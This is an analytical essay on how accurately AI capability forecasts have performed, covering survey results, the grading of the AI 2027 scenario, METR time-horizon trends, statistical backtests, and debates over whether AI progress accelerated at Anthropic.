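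Some people answered the survey before o3 was announced, and others answered knowing its results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which invited people to take part in the following year's survey, ranks 138 people from the earlier group and 275 from the later one. According to Epoch AI, the earlier group's median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% too low and the later group's around 10% too high. These must be percentage points, since Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24% had already beaten the earlier group's median for the end of 2025. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%. The combined median of 40% was very close to the outcome, but only because the survey included both groups. If the survey had closed a month sooner, FrontierMath would probably have been its least accurate forecast.

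The starting scores were unreliable too. The organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 27 points above 35% but only 17 points above 45%, less than half the 37-point gain from 45% that followed. We can't tell how many respondents would have raised their forecasts if they had known about the higher score.

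SWE-bench Verified had at least three candidates for the record score. The original survey materials gave 55%, another system reached 62% in December, and o3 reportedly scored 71.7%. The organisers didn't accept the o3 score because it came from the best of five attempts and their rules allowed only one. Some respondents nevertheless took about 72% as the record, argued that it was on the steep part of an S-curve, and forecast a score near 90%, while others still reasoned from 55%.

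Different people also measured the starting and final scores. FrontierMath's starting score of 24% was OpenAI's own figure for o3, while Epoch AI, which supplied the final 40.7%, never measured o3 above about 18.7%. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of the seven tasks, although the question specified all seven. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first published an OSWorld outcome of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, so a forecast of 66% would have gone from almost exactly right to 6.6 points too low without any change in the models.

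Quoting only the median hides that some people forecast an average RE-Bench score above 1.82, the highest possible by Epoch AI's calculation. It also hides how little independent evidence these five suites provide, since Epoch AI notes that performance on them is quite correlated.

### Did the respondents extend a trend?

Forecasters mostly didn't extend past trends, judging by the few dozen who explained their reasoning. On RE-Bench, people with middling forecasts tended to rely on past rates of improvement, but they used different data and so got different answers. Those who forecast a score of 1.2 or more expected companies to optimize for this kind of task and reasoning models to be good at it. On OSWorld, the optimists saw an engineering problem that more effort would solve, whereas the pessimists thought it required visual skills that language models lack. FrontierMath was only about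 a month old when o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%, so there was no trend to extend.

The crowd did worst on Cybench. Epoch AI attributes the miss partly to respondents who didn't extrapolate existing benchmark trends and instead wrote that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Extrapolation might have done better, but nobody recorded an extrapolated forecast beforehand.

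The survey is good evidence that informed people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead, but weak evidence for any particular curve, because respondents combined past rates with guesses about what companies would train for and ideas about where scores level off. If the forecasts were right because respondents correctly guessed what companies would optimize for, that would even fit the idea that developers' targets create the smooth curve.

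The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts is even weaker evidence about longer-term predictions. Half the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI Futures Project suggests that the crowd's approximate accuracy on benchmarks "would naively indicate" that such machines are roughly on track for 2030. But respondents who expected them later predicted the benchmarks equally well (slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance), so the scores can't settle which group is right about when the machines will arrive.

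METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study with experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Both groups thought that scores above human level on RE-Bench would not be very informative about the automation of AI research. Many already expected models to saturate the benchmark by 2027. They considered success on month-long research projects much more informative.

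### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The survey's largest miss was on AI company revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

Here many respondents did extrapolate, typically assuming that revenue would double or triple each year. The starting value was again part of the problem. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But even tripling Epoch AI's figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. This was a fairly clear failure of extrapolation, because growth was faster than the forecasters had assumed.

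They made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting the share of Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%. It was about 0.6%.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% to a rise in cybersecurity risk, 65% to a rise in model autonomy and 30% to a rise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three happened, according to the final results. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. But in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the last of these questions unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced the framework that defined the ratings. Without it the average is 0.14, which is much better than a coin flip. A single decision by the organisers determines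 whether these forecasts look worse than useless or fairly good. (They did void a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI stopped rating it.)

The results of these questions, which ended with 2025, are now known. In this survey, forecasters did better on benchmarks than on the wider effects of AI. One plausible reason is that benchmarks have more and better past data. Another is that companies can aim for a benchmark score in a way they can't aim for a Gallup poll result. The pattern may not be general, since Prieto counts benchmark scores among the biggest surprises of the earlier tournament, alongside computing power and economic indicators.

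### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, with numerical predictions that the group could check later. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that progress is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as predicted. The overall pace at the end of 2025 was about 0.65.

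The average pace depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted. If all 15 count equally, the mean is 0.75 and the median 0.84. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the group didn't want that category to dominate, so it preferred to average by category, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. This choice seems reasonable, and it is reassuring that forecasters grading themselves preferred the method that gave the less flattering figure.

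The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The 2025 survey also overestimated scores on this suite. Companies treated the suite as their main coding test for a while, so optimization by developers evidently doesn't guarantee steady gains. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion.

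The group's time horizon forecast can be graded against two curves. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph the group originally published. That graph showed a different curve because of an error, but readers who saw it in April 2025 would reasonably have taken it as the forecast.

Unlike most predictions in the AI Digest survey, this one came from extending a curve, but the 1.04 supports only the early part of that curve. The curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, which would require very rapid acceleration. Such a curve can be nearly the same as an ordinary exponential for the first eight months, so I don't think the 2025 result counts as a success for the accelerating version. The end of 2026 will be a much stricter test.

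The prediction about AI's effect on software research scored poorly for a different reason. AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up this work when the scenario began, so its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. In replies to readers, the group acknowledges that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a second grading, from August, which puts the pace at roughly 70–90%. The group had dropped its older predictions since the first grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and with them the SWE-bench miss, so the new figure doesn't show that progress had sped up. The grades for 2025 are final, but the scenario runs through 2027 and most of its important claims are still unresolved.

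### Forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In one question, they forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

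The table converts the medians into doubling times over the 255 days from the opening of the survey to 31 December. For comparison, it adds the AI 2027 curve and a forecast that extends a four-month doubling time, the estimate one forecaster adopted in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days |
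| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Four-month doubling | 6.4 hours | 122 days |
| AI 2027 curve | about 120 hours | 40 days |

The median forecasts from experts and superforecasters implied a doubling time very close to METR's original estimate of 212 days. They therefore fit the long-run trend better than the faster recent one, whether or not the forecasters calculated it. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast and most of the way to the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

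The question isn't settled, but the panel's forecasts look too low. A final figure well above 3.5 hours would be evidence against the 212-day rate and the panel's judgment, but it would still be consistent with faster exponential growth.

The panel's longer-range forecasts are slower than the trend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Doubling every 212 days from 1.5 hours would reach eight hours in September 2027. To go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to between two and a half and just over three years. This is only a rough reading, because medians for separate questions needn't describe any one person's view. Because these forecasts disagree with the trend, they can test whether it predicts better than expert judgment,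 which the 2025 survey could not. The trend will have predicted better if models reach eight hours in 2027.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were less cautious about the near term. In April, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance that a model would reach a three-hour horizon at 80% reliability during 2026. The Mythos Preview measurement met that condition within weeks.

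### The 2026 survey

The second AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. None of its year-end questions can settle before 31 December. Manifold runs markets on several of them, which show the expectations of traders rather than those of the survey's respondents.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* concerns the trend itself. The answer options range from under three months to over seven, and the median implied by the prices is about 3.9 months. This is a more direct test of the rate than any question in the 2025 survey, because a forecaster who is good at guessing the next model's score but wrong about the rate will still get it wrong.

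The rule lets the organisers use an updated METR suite if it is "a clear successor" whose tasks are about as difficult at the same length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Someone will therefore have to decide whether the updated suite qualifies. Faisal puts the doubling time from that update at roughly 3.6 months, close to the traders' median.

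The decision matters because METR's January update had already made the trend steeper. The AI Futures Project cited this as one reason its forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time early in the year, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

The April prices in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* imply a median of about 174. That is five points above Cotra's forecast, which followed the existing trend, so the traders were betting that progress would speed up. The February prices in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* imply a median of about 64% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Both markets are still open.

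### AI models as forecasters

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast scientific advances, including advances in AI. Their suite, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026. They compared six models on events after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

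The models were good at identifying how an advance would happen. GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, all six models were right close to 50% of the time, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. When the models were asked for a date, the dates they gave were usually too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o.

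Some of that lateness is probably an artifact of how the researchers chose the events. Every dated event in CUSP had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's knowledge ends in August 2025, so its test events all fall within about seven months, and any answer after March 2026 must be late. The sample leaves out advances that the model expected in 2026 but that still haven't happened, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic.

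The comparison with a simple baseline has a related flaw. Wu and colleagues score dates as

score = e^(−0.1|Δt|)

where Δt is the error in months. GPT-5.4 scored 0.27, while always giving the average date of the test events scored 0.86, equivalent to an error of about a month and a half. But nobody could have known that average in advance.

The models predicted the timing of advances better in AI, where their average score was 0.48, than in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine, where their averages ranged from 0.20 to 0.29. On a sample of 100 AI events, people given the same background material as GPT-4o answered about 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 53% for the model. But many of the events had already happened when people answered, and the researchers could only ask them to skip the ones they recognised.

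CUSP also includes questions about events that had not yet happened, which avoids the selection problem. For one question, models had to predict when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, would reach 83%, given that it was 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. The forecasts were clearly wrong, but this is a single question, and it included only the latest record, without the earlier scores a forecaster would need to extend a trend.

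## Predicting later models from earlier ones

Recorded forecasts are scarce, and most mix past trends with judgment. A backtest provides many more predictions, each made by an explicit rule. An analyst picks a cutoff date, fits a curve to the models released before it, predicts the later ones and records the errors. The analyst then moves the cutoff forward, usually by one model, and repeats the process until the data run out.

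Each prediction in the table starts from one model's measured 50% horizon and doubles it every 212 days, METR's original doubling time, until a later model's release. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) and Cotra give the horizons for 2025 models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cotra also gives the figure for Opus 4.6. Errors are in doublings, log₂(measured/predicted), so an error of 1 means the measured horizon was twice the predicted one.

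| Starting model | Later model | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 70 min | 92 min | +0.40 |
| o3 | Grok 4 | 121 min | 110 min | −0.14 |
| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 121 min | 137 min | +0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3 hours | about 5 hours | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4 hours | about 12 hours | +0.9 |

The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.53 doublings. Four of the five predictions were too low, and the errors add up to almost two doublings, so the last horizon was 3.9 times as long as steady growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have predicted. This suggests acceleration, though a steady trend with uneven steps can also produce a run of misses in one direction.

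### How large an error is normal

Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) derives the errors to expect when a technology improves as a random walk with drift. In such a process, the logarithm of performance rises by an average amount at each step, plus a random shock:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + shock

Here y is the horizon in doublings, μ is the average growth per step (the drift), and the shocks have standard deviation s. The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they average the last m steps and add k times that average to the latest value. The k future shocks contribute a variance of s²k. The estimated drift has a variance of s²/m, and multiplying the drift by k multiplies its variance by k². Together:

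variance = s²(k + k²/m)

Suppose s is 0.6 doublings, a little more than the typical error in the table. Ge and colleagues used a list of 15 record-setting models, so m is 14. The variance of a forecast four steps ahead is 0.36 × (4 + 16/14) = 1.85, so the standard deviation is 1.36 doublings, or a factor of 2.6 in either direction. A forecast of 20 hours would have a 95% interval from about 3 to 127 hours.

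That is far too wide to distinguish the growth rates people argue about. If the four steps take eight months, a seven-month doubling time gives 1.14 doublings and a four-month one gives 2. The difference of 0.86 is well under one standard deviation.

For the five steps in the table, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.56 doublings. The total miss of 1.96 doublings is only 1.3 times that, and a random walk with an unchanged rate would miss by at least as much about one time in five. This result depends heavily on s, though. If s were 0.3, the same miss would be 2.5 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The formula also assumes equal time steps, but the gaps between these models range from 29 to about 109 days.

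A longer list of backtest errors can give a false sense of precision, because errors from overlapping windows of the same data are correlated. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) simulates this problem. Its standard set-up had 200 series of 50 periods each, and the moving cutoff produced 990 forecast errors per series, or 198,000 in total. The researchers then simulated 198,000 separate series of seven periods and took one error from each. These errors behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution.

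AI has only one history, so nobody can repeat the forecast test on independent histories of real models. If GPT-5 is unusually good, it affects the forecast error in every window that includes it. Thirty errors from 15 models therefore provide at most 15 independent observations.

### Why hindsight makes the test weaker

A backtest may fit the curve without the later models, but the analyst already knew how those models had performed when choosing which curves to try and which series to study. The table above has the same weakness. METR published the 212-day rate before o3 came out, but these six models were chosen later.

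Trying many curves makes this worse. If eight curves are equally good and have independent errors, the one with the lowest error will on average look 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical one, purely by luck. Curves fitted to the same data tend to make similar errors, so the advantage from luck is smaller in practice, but the best score will still somewhat overstate that curve's accuracy.

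Analysts are more likely to choose a suite on which scores rose steadily for years than one with scores that jumped around. A successful backtest on the steady suite partly reflects that choice. An advance forecast can't be selected in this way, provided its author publishes it whatever happens.

Backtests are nevertheless much better than R-squared for comparing curves, because they penalise overfitting.

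### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most thorough backtest of capability trends is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics suites, including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a suite in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

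Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. The slowest was a single straight line, y = a + bt. The fastest was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀. Between them were a line with one automatically chosen break, several smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. (Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering.)

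The team also prepared the data in four ways, which helps with artifacts from the choice of models. One version kept only record-breaking models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a line between consecutive records. Drawing a line prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

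At each cutoff, Epoch AI measured the root-mean-square error of the predictions for the next six months. It had chosen this window as the main test in advance, but it also calculated errors for the next model alone and for three, nine and twelve months. To check how much the rankings depended on particular data points, it repeated the comparison with one observation removed at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time for daily data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best.

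The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data.

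This is fairly strong evidence against a constant growth rate since 2023. It is weaker evidence for the split between reasoning and other models, because that split was chosen in hindsight. At the first cutoffs, January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for the Epoch index, no reasoning model was on the market, so a forecaster would have had no reason to plan a second line and no points to fit it to. A fairer comparison uses the curve whose break is estimated only from data before each cutoff.

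The eight curves did not include a random walk with drift, which would have been a useful baseline. After a sudden jump, a straight line fitted to all the past data stays too low for many successive windows. A random walk starts from the latest record, so it misses the jump once and then continues from the new level. Some of the straight line's disadvantage may therefore come from the jump rather than from faster growth afterwards.

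METR's units probably don't explain the acceleration. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the range from 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy to cross. That range would mostly have made earlier progress look faster than it was, which would hide a later acceleration.

### What WeirdML adds

WeirdML was the only one of the four measures on which Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a computer can check the answers.

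One would expect this contrast between WeirdML and the three accelerating measures if the acceleration came partly from what developers chose to target. The contrast could also reflect a lack of data. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope could easily go unnoticed. The three accelerating measures also cover many of the same models, so they aren't independent confirmations. A backtest on a suite with a longer history that developers don't target would be much more informative than a fourth measure of programming or mathematics.

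Other prediction methods also had trouble when reasoning models arrived. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether records of how models solve easy problems can predict their ability on harder ones. For each half-year, the researchers calibrated their methods on models from the previous one. The best method had an AI judge compare pairs of solutions, and its squared error over late 2025 and early 2026 was about a fifth of the baseline's.

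But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods. A method can have a low average error over many cutoffs and still fail when developers change how they build models, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

### A sigmoid that levelled off too soon

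An accelerating curve isn't the only rival to METR's exponential. The S-curve, or sigmoid, that Ge and colleagues published in February 2026 has this formula:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling, which is twice the horizon at the inflection. The inflection is on 6 June 2025, between the releases of o3 (92 minutes, 16 April) and Grok 4 (110 minutes, 9 July). A straight line between the two gives a horizon of 103 minutes on 6 June, and so a ceiling of about 206 minutes. This estimate should be close, since the average squared error of 27 means that the curve typically missed a model's horizon by about five minutes.

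| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low end of the 95% interval | 5.3 hours | 1.5 |

The sigmoid's forecast failed almost immediately. The preprint's data ended with a model from November, but METR had added Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the preprint's date. Opus 4.6 followed within two weeks of the preprint, and even the low end of its interval is well above the sigmoid's ceiling. METR changed its suite in January, which could account for part of Opus 4.6's excess, but the Opus 4.5 result came from the old suite.

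The fit was so good on the old data partly because it measured errors in minutes. A curve that is off by 10% for GPT-5 has a squared error of 188, while one that is off by a factor of ten for GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, has a squared error of only 0.09. The last few models therefore determined nearly all of the fitted curve's shape, and their growth over a few months happened to look like the middle of an S-curve.

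METR also warns that early data may not determine a sigmoid's ceiling. On the far left of the curve, σ(x) is nearly e^x, so h ≈ γe^(δ₂) × e^(δ₁d), and the data determine only the product γe^(δ₂). Ceilings of ten hours and ten thousand hours can then fit almost equally well with different values of δ₂, and small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The failure of one sigmoid therefore rules out levelling off at three and a half hours, but growth could still level off at a longer horizon.

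Ge and colleagues, who had disclaimed any forecast, also considered continued exponential growth plausible and called for later data to decide between the models. Their more interesting proposal was that the horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid, with inflections on 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026 respectively. The idea is that a new technology can take over when an old one levels off, so a series of S-curves looks like one long exponential. The paper proves a version of this for a plain product of sigmoids. Before the first inflection, the product of k factors that each grow like e^x grows like e^(kx). The exponent then shrinks as each factor levels off, and growth ends when the last one does.

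The growth of that product can only slow down on a logarithmic axis, because the logarithm of a sigmoid never curves upwards. The fitted model avoids this limit because of the "1 +", which allows reasoning to add almost nothing at first and then raise growth sharply. So the model can describe an acceleration like the one Epoch AI found, but the theorem doesn't predict one.

The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so models released before then can do little to distinguish the two. Both curves were already too low well before that date. If the time horizon had doubled every 212 days from GPT-5's level, as in METR's trend, it would have been about four hours in early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

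The two-part curve also implies a rough ceiling. The same rate gives about six hours on 6 June 2026, when reasoning is halfway to its limit. The total can therefore roughly double at most, to about 12 hours, not counting any growth left in the base ability. Faisal reports a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is more than three times that ceiling, but the figure comes from the new suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, so the scales may not match.

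The predicted plateau was conditional on no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. That condition is fair, but the authors didn't specify in advance how to recognise such a breakthrough, so they could cite any model above the ceiling as evidence of one.

### From a backtest to a real forecast

A sensible use of backtesting is to choose a method on old data and then publish its predictions for new models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this with six methods. Each started from either a model's release date or the computing power that went into training it. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly with a sigmoid. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, z, and then a sigmoid to convert it into a score:

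z = cx + d
score = σ(ez + f)

One general measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

The team divided 38 models into four groups by date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and tested it on the next, then added that group to the training data and repeated. The table gives the typical errors for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

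| Starting point | Directly to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

PC-1 with release dates did best, but the researchers chose Elo with release dates for their forecasts because Elo ratings were available for almost every frontier model. The ranking is rather uncertain because few models counted as frontier and some test windows were only two months long.

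Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026. They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best public scaffolds because scores differed greatly between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. The outcomes in this table are the end-of-2025 scores from the AI Digest survey.

| Suite | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffolds | Outcome |
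|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The record scores are best compared with the forecasts for the best scaffolds, which missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench, a typical error of 12. The backtest had suggested a typical error of 9.5 points, so it was only slightly too optimistic, even though the real forecasts were made most of a year ahead. However, two results are very little evidence.

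On Cybench, extrapolation did a little better than the survey's median of 62%, although the paper came out a few weeks after the survey closed. On RE-Bench, it did much worse than the survey's median of 1.1. The researchers had warned that METR, which supplied the RE-Bench scores, had made little effort to get the models' best performance. They had also warned that their data mostly predated reasoning models, so progress might be faster than they predicted.

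They forecast that models would match the human expert on RE-Bench in December 2026, which was about a year too late. The result still fell within their 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide accurately reflects how weakly the data constrained the date, but it would have been very hard to prove wrong.

### A jump or a steeper slope at Anthropic?

The latest claim of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and Anthropic estimates any speed-up by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and taking the ratio of their slopes.

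METR estimated that progress on the AECI was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest of these implies hardly any acceleration. The choice of method therefore adds at least as much uncertainty as the noise in the data. METR also noted that overfitting to benchmarks, or Anthropic's comparatively slow progress in the earlier period, could have raised the estimate.

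METR's overall judgment drew on more than this index. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times that pace. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have chosen a method to produce one.

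Much of the dispute is about Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than Anthropic's earlier models. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above a line through those models' scores, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above the line. One unusually good model could therefore have raised the curve once without speeding up later progress.

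A single jump in scores and a steeper slope look alike over a short period. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year and four new models come out over six months. The table shows how far above the old trend line each model would score if the rate had doubled. It also shows the single jump that best fits those scores.

| Months after the change | Rate doubles | Single jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
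| 3 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 12 (not yet measured) | 15.0 | 4.7 |

During the six months, the two explanations' predictions never differ by more than 2.8 points. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, four scores exactly on the doubled line would favour that line over the jump by less than three to one. With a standard error of 2 points, they would favour it by nine to one. After a year, the predictions would differ by more than ten points, and one good measurement could be enough to tell the explanations apart.

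An analyst can also fit both at once:

points above the old line = J + cu

J is the jump, c is the increase in slope and u is the time since the change. In this example, the errors in J and c have a correlation of about −0.9, so a slightly larger jump can almost completely offset a slightly smaller increase in slope. Spreading the same four models over a year would halve the standard error of c, and adding more models within the six months would help much less.

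The actual scores seem to rule out a jump alone, though allowing for one lowers the estimated acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a jump with no change in slope is a defensible reading of the public models, but not once METR's data on unreleased models are included. Those data raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gives 1.69.

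The estimated rate of improvement also depends on which models are included. In dprkay's graphs, the Mythos models improve by 27 to 29 points a year, while a line that excludes them and relies mainly on Opus rises by 34.8. Those rates can't both last, because the weaker Opus models would soon overtake Mythos. Opus may be catching up by learning from the stronger model's outputs, in which case its steep slope is temporary.

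Showing that the slope really increased doesn't show why. METR estimated that AI contributed about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, from the same kind of training.

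If so, the two speed-ups don't multiply to make AI progress four times as fast as before 2024. The industry record sped up only once, roughly doubling its pace in 2024 when OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's later speed-up let it catch up and take over the record, but its new pace is only somewhat faster than OpenAI's. The explanations also lead to different forecasts for 2027. Anthropic's new line should stay roughly straight if the company has had a single late speed-up, but keep getting steeper if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development.

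## Testing a trend on newly written tasks

A backtest checks a curve against models that weren't used to fit it, but it uses the same tasks. If developers trained on those tasks, or researchers kept the ones on which progress looked steady, later models will probably continue the pattern, and the backtest will succeed even if the trend is an artifact of the tasks. One way to check for this is to write new tasks by the same procedure and run the models on those too.

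Either kind of fitting should make results worse on the new tasks. A model that saw a problem's solution during training gets little help from it on a different problem. Analysts who chose tasks, weights or a curve after looking at the results can't have tailored those choices to tasks that nobody had run yet.

A drop on the new tasks is, by itself, weak evidence against the trend. If every model loses about the same amount, the old suite made the models look more capable than they were, but the estimated growth rate doesn't change. The drop casts doubt on the growth rate only if newer models lose more than older ones.

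### Equal average losses, different trends

Suppose developers release four models six months apart, and researchers rebuild the suite. The table gives two ways it could turn out.

| Model | Old suite | Fresh suite, equal losses | Fresh suite, growing losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 48% |
| D (newest) | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| Gain per year | 20 points | 20 points | 12 points |

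The average loss is ten points in both cases. If every model loses the same amount, the models still gain 20 points a year. If newer models lose more, the gain falls to 12 points a year, which means two-fifths of the original trend was specific to the old tasks.

To tell these cases apart, the analyst runs the same models on both suites, with the same scaffold and budget, and fits a line:

fresh score = m + offset + b(old score − m)

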